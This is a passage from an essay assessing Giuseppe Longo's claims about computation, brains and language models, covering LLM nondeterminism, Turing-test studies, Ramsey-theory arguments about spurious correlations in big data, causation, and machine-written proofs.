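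Longo replies that true software can run on any suitable hardware. Students in Manchester built a working Turing machine out of Lego in 2012. He will accept that biologists have separated life's software from its hardware when they can transfer a genetic program to DNA made of Lego and get a working cell. He also thinks the metaphor has done harm. Molecules in a cell meet partly by chance, with probabilities that depend on their surroundings. Biologists who expected them to fit together exactly, like a key in a lock, paid little attention to industrial chemicals that fit loosely but still disturb hormones.

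DNA does have something in common with a program, though. Cells translate groups of three DNA letters into the building blocks of proteins using a table that is nearly the same in all living things. The sequence can also be stored outside the cell and put back. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute built the genome of a bacterium from a sequence in a computer file and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided as the first species. The sequence stayed the same when its material changed completely, which is part of what Longo asks for. But the experiment needed a living cell to read the new DNA, and nobody has made such a cell from other materials. Longo's argument is stronger here than against Wolfram, because biologists can change a cell's surroundings and see how much depends on them.

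### Can a person be restarted?

The restart test is hard to apply to people. In a note to the 2002 essay, Longo suggests putting a thousand questions to a person and a machine, and the same thousand the next day. The person's answers will differ in wording but keep a continuity of meaning. But the person remembers the first day, so for a fair comparison the machine should also keep its record of that day, and then its answers may change too.

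The interrogator would also learn much less from a typed conversation than from a pendulum's path. An unmeasurably small change in a neuron may alter a reply, but the new reply is usually another ordinary sentence, which a machine can also produce.

Continuity would matter more if the brain used it to compute something that no digital machine can. In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that, in theory, a network of artificial neurons can compute things that no Turing machine can if the strengths of its connections are exact real numbers. A single connection can then hold infinitely many digits. But Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that common kinds of noise reduce such networks to the power of a machine with finitely many states. Real neurons are noisy, so the small fluctuations that Longo stresses are a reason to doubt that continuity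 gives the brain any extra computing power.

### Do language models repeat themselves?

In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, Longo extends the point about repetition to large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. He says that as long as the data stay the same, the same question gets the same answer, letter for letter. He argues that companies added randomness to give an illusion of creativity. For example, the program may draw the next token at random from the k most probable ones, or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

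In practice, models' answers vary even without this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to tell them about Richard Feynman, with the program always taking the most probable token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

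The cause was rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. The server handles users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that changing the number or type of chips, or the batch size, shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

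Longo is therefore wrong about how these systems behave in ordinary use, and Pitrat's 2002 objection is more accurate. But Horace He and his colleagues then rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Longo's principle survives, because no one could make a river repeat itself exactly in this way. It is hard to see what the principle shows about intelligence, though, since the repaired model is no less capable than the one that varied.

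### Passing for human

Machines have meanwhile become good at Turing's imitation game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction the figure was 36 per cent, and for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, it was 23 per cent. Interrogators were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 in character, compared with Turing's predicted maximum of 70 per cent.

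In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. They set no time limit, and all but one of their participants identified the machine. We can't tell how much the extra time mattered, because the two studies also used different models and instructions. But their opposite results show that "passing the Turing test" means little unless we know the conditions.

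None of this shows that the brain is a computer. GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat whether or not it works like one, so Longo is right to distinguish imitating something from modelling it. But the distinction also limits what he can conclude from the pendulum. Even if the brain is a continuous system that no computer follows in detail, a computer could still hold a conversation. To find out whether a machine also models the brain, we would have to compare how the two work inside. Longo allows for some resemblance, and told Bartolini that layered neural networks are a tentative model of how brains change their form, though only "remote shadows" of an animal's brain.

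## Can data and language models replace understanding?

Near the end of the letter, Longo argues against people who think computers have made scientific theories unnecessary. He targets "The End of Theory", a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, former editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. Anderson argued that programs can search huge databases for correlations, and that we can use these to predict and act without knowing what causes them. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", he wrote. He also credited Google's research director, Peter Norvig, with the idea that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied that he had never said this and that the idea was silly.

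Longo tells Turing that mathematics can refute Anderson. The proof is in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), which he wrote with Cristian Calude. They argue that every large enough database, whatever it is about, contains regularities, and that most of them mean nothing. They don't object to data analysis itself, which they trace back to early astronomers.

### Patterns that nobody can avoid

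One of their theorems comes from the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden. For any number of colours and any length k, there is a threshold such that anyone who colours all the whole numbers from 1 up to it with that many colours will give k equally spaced numbers the same colour.

With two colours and k = 3, the threshold is 9. Colouring the numbers 1 to 8 as RRBBRRBB (R for red, B for blue) avoids three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Adding 9 to this colouring completes such a triple, with 1 and 5 if 9 is red, or with 7 and 8 if it is blue.

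Every other colouring of 1 to 9 fails too. Suppose one didn't. If 4 and 6 are both red, then 5 must be blue (because of 4, 5, 6), and so must 2 (2, 4, 6) and 8 (4, 6, 8). But then 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced and all blue. If 4 and 6 are both blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped.

If 4 and 6 differ, then 5 matches one of them. Say 4 and 5 are red and 6 is blue, since the remaining cases only swap the colours or reverse the row. Then:

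- 3 is blue (3, 4, 5), so 9 is red (3, 6, 9)
- 7 is blue (5, 7, 9), so 8 is red (6, 7, 8)
- 1 is blue (1, 5, 9), so 2 is red (1, 2, 3)

Now 2, 5 and 8 are all red, so this colouring fails as well.

Frank Ramsey's theorem is about groups instead of rows. At any party of six, either three people all know one another or three are all strangers. One guest, Ann, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other, so they and Ann all know one another, or the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. The full theorem covers bigger groups and more kinds of relation. Calude and Longo let the relations stand for correlations, so a large enough database must contain a correlated group of any size we choose, even if someone filled it by tossing coins.

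The thresholds grow very fast, though. With two colours, it takes 35 numbers to guarantee four equally spaced ones of the same colour, 178 to guarantee five and 1,132 to guarantee six. Calude and Longo quote a conjecture that 2 to the power k² numbers are always enough to guarantee k, but Timothy Gowers proved a much larger limit, a tower of exponents with five 2s and k + 9 on top.

This guarantees little about a real database. A database of 100 terabytes need not contain even one evenly spaced series of 100 identical binary digits. If a coin is tossed n times, there are fewer than n² ways to pick 100 equally spaced tosses, and each set has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹ of coming out all heads or all tails. The chance that at least one set does so is therefore less than n² × 2⁻⁹⁹. As long as that number is below 1, some sequence of n tosses must contain no such set. This holds up to about n = 8 ×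 10¹⁴, which is 100 terabytes of binary digits.

Longo knows the thresholds are large. In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) he calls the number "truly 'huge'" and jokes that data miners shouldn't mind, since they think bigger is better. The joke is fair as a response to Anderson's slogan, but we still can't conclude anything from the theorems about databases below the threshold.

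### Are larger databases more likely to be random?

Calude and Longo also give an argument that does not need such thresholds. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they count a string of digits as random if no much shorter program can produce it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but far fewer short programs, so the share of strings that can be shortened by a fraction α is less than 2 to the power −αn. This share shrinks quickly as n grows, so nearly all long strings are random. Longo concludes in the letter that the larger the database in which we find regularities, the more likely it is that the data are due to chance.

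This doesn't follow, because the calculation treats all possible strings as equally likely, while a database records things that happened. Nearly every possible arrangement of a million letters is gibberish, and the share of gibberish grows with length, but long novels are no more likely to be gibberish than short ones.

Calude and Longo's own illustration counts against their argument here. They cite a benchmark in which the best compression program shrinks files to about 86.4 per cent of their length, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits would shrink that much with a probability below 10⁻⁸². But the benchmark files did shrink that much, so they were not random strings. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, gives the same counting argument but adds that most digital data come from causal processes, such as genome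 sequencing or television broadcasting.

Later papers have mostly extended the argument rather than attacked it. Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, allow for data in which simple patterns are more likely. They prove that for every learning program there is a size beyond which a dataset that deceives the program is roughly as likely as any other particular dataset. This result is weaker than it sounds, because any particular large dataset is extremely unlikely. The size also depends on the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether a real database has reached that size.

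In real data, simple trends may be a bigger problem than randomness. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, mention that burglary rates have correlated with Neptune's distance from the Sun, because both happened to move steadily over a few years. In their simulations, false correlations were far more common between smooth, simple series than between irregular ones. Their exact formula for this can't be right, since two rows of n coin tosses are identical with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is far higher than the formula allows. But the simulations don't depend on the formula and suggest that we should trust a correlation more when the data are complicated, which is nearly the opposite of Longo's conclusion.

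### Wide data, long data and fresh data

"More data" can mean more variables or more observations of each variable. Adding variables increases the number of chance correlations, while adding observations makes them weaker. Among 1,000 unrelated variables there are 499,500 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about 25,000 of them will look correlated by chance. The correlation between two unrelated variables is typically around 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000.

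Testing on new data removes most of the coincidences. Of those 25,000 pairs, about 1,250 will pass a second test on new observations and about 60 will pass a third, while a strong real connection should keep passing. Each test needs unused data, because a researcher who keeps trying patterns against the same test data will eventually find one that fits by luck.

We can also measure how much regularity to expect from chance alone. In *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2017) use A. W. Goodman's formula, which shows that at least about a quarter of all trios in a large network must be either fully linked or fully unlinked. They tested it on trade among 214 countries, linking each country to its main trading partners. In this network, 85 per cent of trios were fully linked or fully unlinked, compared with the formula's minimum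 of 24.7 per cent.

Pawliuk and Waddell could not rule out chance as the explanation for this pattern. Only 1,363 of the 22,791 possible links exist, about 6 per cent, so about 83 per cent of the trios in a random network with as many links would also fit the pattern, nearly all of them unlinked. But fully linked trios make up 0.2 per cent of the total, roughly ten times what the random network would give. So the data do contain real structure, and we can find it by comparing them with chance.

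*Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* (2018), a follow-up to Calude and Longo's paper, accepts that a dataset with more patterns than Goodman's formula requires might not be random. Olivier (2020), in *Digital Forensics and the Big Data Deluge*, is more pessimistic, warning courts that it is generally impossible to tell real knowledge from patterns produced by the size of a dataset alone.

His main example is the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. An expert squared a risk of 1 in 8,543 to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two natural deaths. He had assumed that deaths in one family are independent, although a shared genetic cause could link them. Clark went to prison and was freed in 2003 after a second appeal. But the case didn't involve big data, and a bigger and better-analysed set of data would have helped her.

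### What correlations leave out

Calude and Longo have a better objection to Anderson, which doesn't rely on Ramsey. They describe a survey of 56,000 students at the University of Illinois in which heavier drinkers had lower grades. With so many students, the correlation is unlikely to be an accident, and it may well hold for next year's students too. But the university can't tell from this whether grades would rise if students drank less, because drinking may harm their work, or students in trouble may drink to forget it. The university doesn't need to know which is true to predict grades, but it does to improve them. Anderson's claim that correlation is enough therefore fails for many of the decisions people face.

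They also question prediction from past cases, because a system may take too long to return to an earlier state. A physical system that obeys fixed laws will often return close to an earlier state, but the average time before it does is 1 divided by the probability of that state. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and every second a randomly chosen ball is moved to the other urn, the balls will all be back in the first urn after an average of 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about three trillion times the age of the universe. *Big Data* (2018) makes the related objection that no amount of data is enough to predict systems that are very sensitive to small inaccuracies.

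Calude and Longo quote a warning that weather forecasts based only on past observations soon run into trouble. Learning programs have since done much better than this suggests. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records and beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. It had learned how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, so it did not need to find an identical day in the past. But this only partly supports Anderson, because scientists had used physical models to fill the gaps in those records.

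### Networks and averages

Longo's worry that networks make people average rests on a comparison with physics that is looser than he suggests. In the simplest model of a magnet in which every atom responds to the average of all the others, the atoms line up when it is cold and point in all directions when it is hot. So conformity depends on how strongly neighbours influence each other as well as on how many there are, and Longo has no figures for the strength of that influence among people.

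Longo's complaint about the two-year impact factor is more concrete. Researchers in a popular field can collect many citations for a small advance, while he says that mathematicians and physicists may need ten years just to understand a difficult result in a new direction. Citation counts over two years are bound to undervalue such work, though this doesn't show that they have made science less original.

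### Clouds, hurricanes and language models

In his 2025 essay on language models, Longo returns to the physics of averages. Such a model calculates which words are likely to follow others, so after "Marie's favourite dish is" it rates "pizza" as more likely than "wood". It may produce a sentence that nobody has written before. Longo compares this to the shape of a hurricane or a cloud, which is new and unpredictable but not creative. If we see an aunt's profile in a cloud, we put it there ourselves. Likewise, he argues, the model's sentences have meaning only because people wrote meaningful sentences in the data and other people read the output.

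He contrasts this with a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard and risks failing in front of her audience, and with the astronomers who chose to look at the planets from the Sun's point of view, though no data required it. He thinks language models can only produce "a sort of mechanised common sense".

A language model's output need not be average, even if Longo is right that the model risks nothing and means nothing by its words. His description leaves out the later training in which developers reward a model for correct answers, including ones it seldom gave at first. The cloud comparison also fails where we can check the result, because whether a program runs or a proof is valid does not depend on what a reader sees in it.

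### Proofs by contradiction

Longo makes two testable claims about mathematics. The first is that every new proof needs new concepts and structures, which come from human history and meaning. The second is that language models cannot produce certain proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a statement and derives something impossible. Following a 2023 article by Reinhard Oldenburg, he argues that the chain from the assumption to the contradiction is too long for current methods. He adds "and possible?" in brackets, so he isn't sure that the limit is permanent.

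Proofs by contradiction are not in themselves an obstacle for language models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and wrote full proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs routinely use arguments by contradiction.

Olympiad proofs are shorter than many research proofs, but long chains of reasoning are probably less of an obstacle than Longo thought, because a model can write down intermediate results and continue from them. His other claim is too broad, because a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. Olympiad organisers, for example, choose problems that contestants can solve with concepts they already know.

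### Wages and politics

Longo thinks the promise of machines that surpass us is also politically useful. He argues that the "myth of replacement" lets employers cut wages, whereas AI that assists people would raise their skills and pay. In his view, the publicity about computers beating champions at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 taught young people that they are worth little and should accept whatever work they are offered.

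Longo's mechanism is plausible because the threat of replacement can weaken workers in a wage negotiation even if the machine would do the job badly, but he gives no wage figures. If machines can do the work, wages may also fall because employers have a cheaper alternative, and then replacement is not a myth. Telling workers that AI can't replace them helps them less as AI becomes more capable.

He also connects AI with a politics that values ignorance. If machines can answer every question, he asks, why should anyone read or study? He says leaders can then rule by short, violent slogans, and that the richest promoters of superhuman AI finance politicians whose shouted slogans recall Hitler. Contempt for learning is much older than language models, and Longo offers no evidence that using them changes how people vote. His worry about schools is easier to agree with, because students who hand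 over all their reading and writing to AI lose practice in both.

Longo calls the whole system a "digital empire", which is also the title of a book he published with Lassègue in 2025. They accept that people in countries with corrupt institutions may have good reasons to welcome digital tools.

### Solving and understanding

Longo can also defend understanding without claiming anything about what machines can't do. Calude and Longo recall that Chinese doctors in the tenth century noticed that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe one, and later confirmed this by inoculating large numbers of people. The correlation was useful, but it gave no guidance on other diseases. Once nineteenth-century researchers understood infection by microbes, they could look for vaccines against other diseases, and Louis Pasteur developed them for anthrax and rabies.

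Mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof didn't show them why four colours are enough.

But a machine's proof can still lead to understanding. If it is short enough to read, mathematicians can study it as they would a colleague's, and they may find an idea in it that helps with other problems. Whether they study it will depend partly on whether universities and companies reward this slower work once the problem counts as solved.
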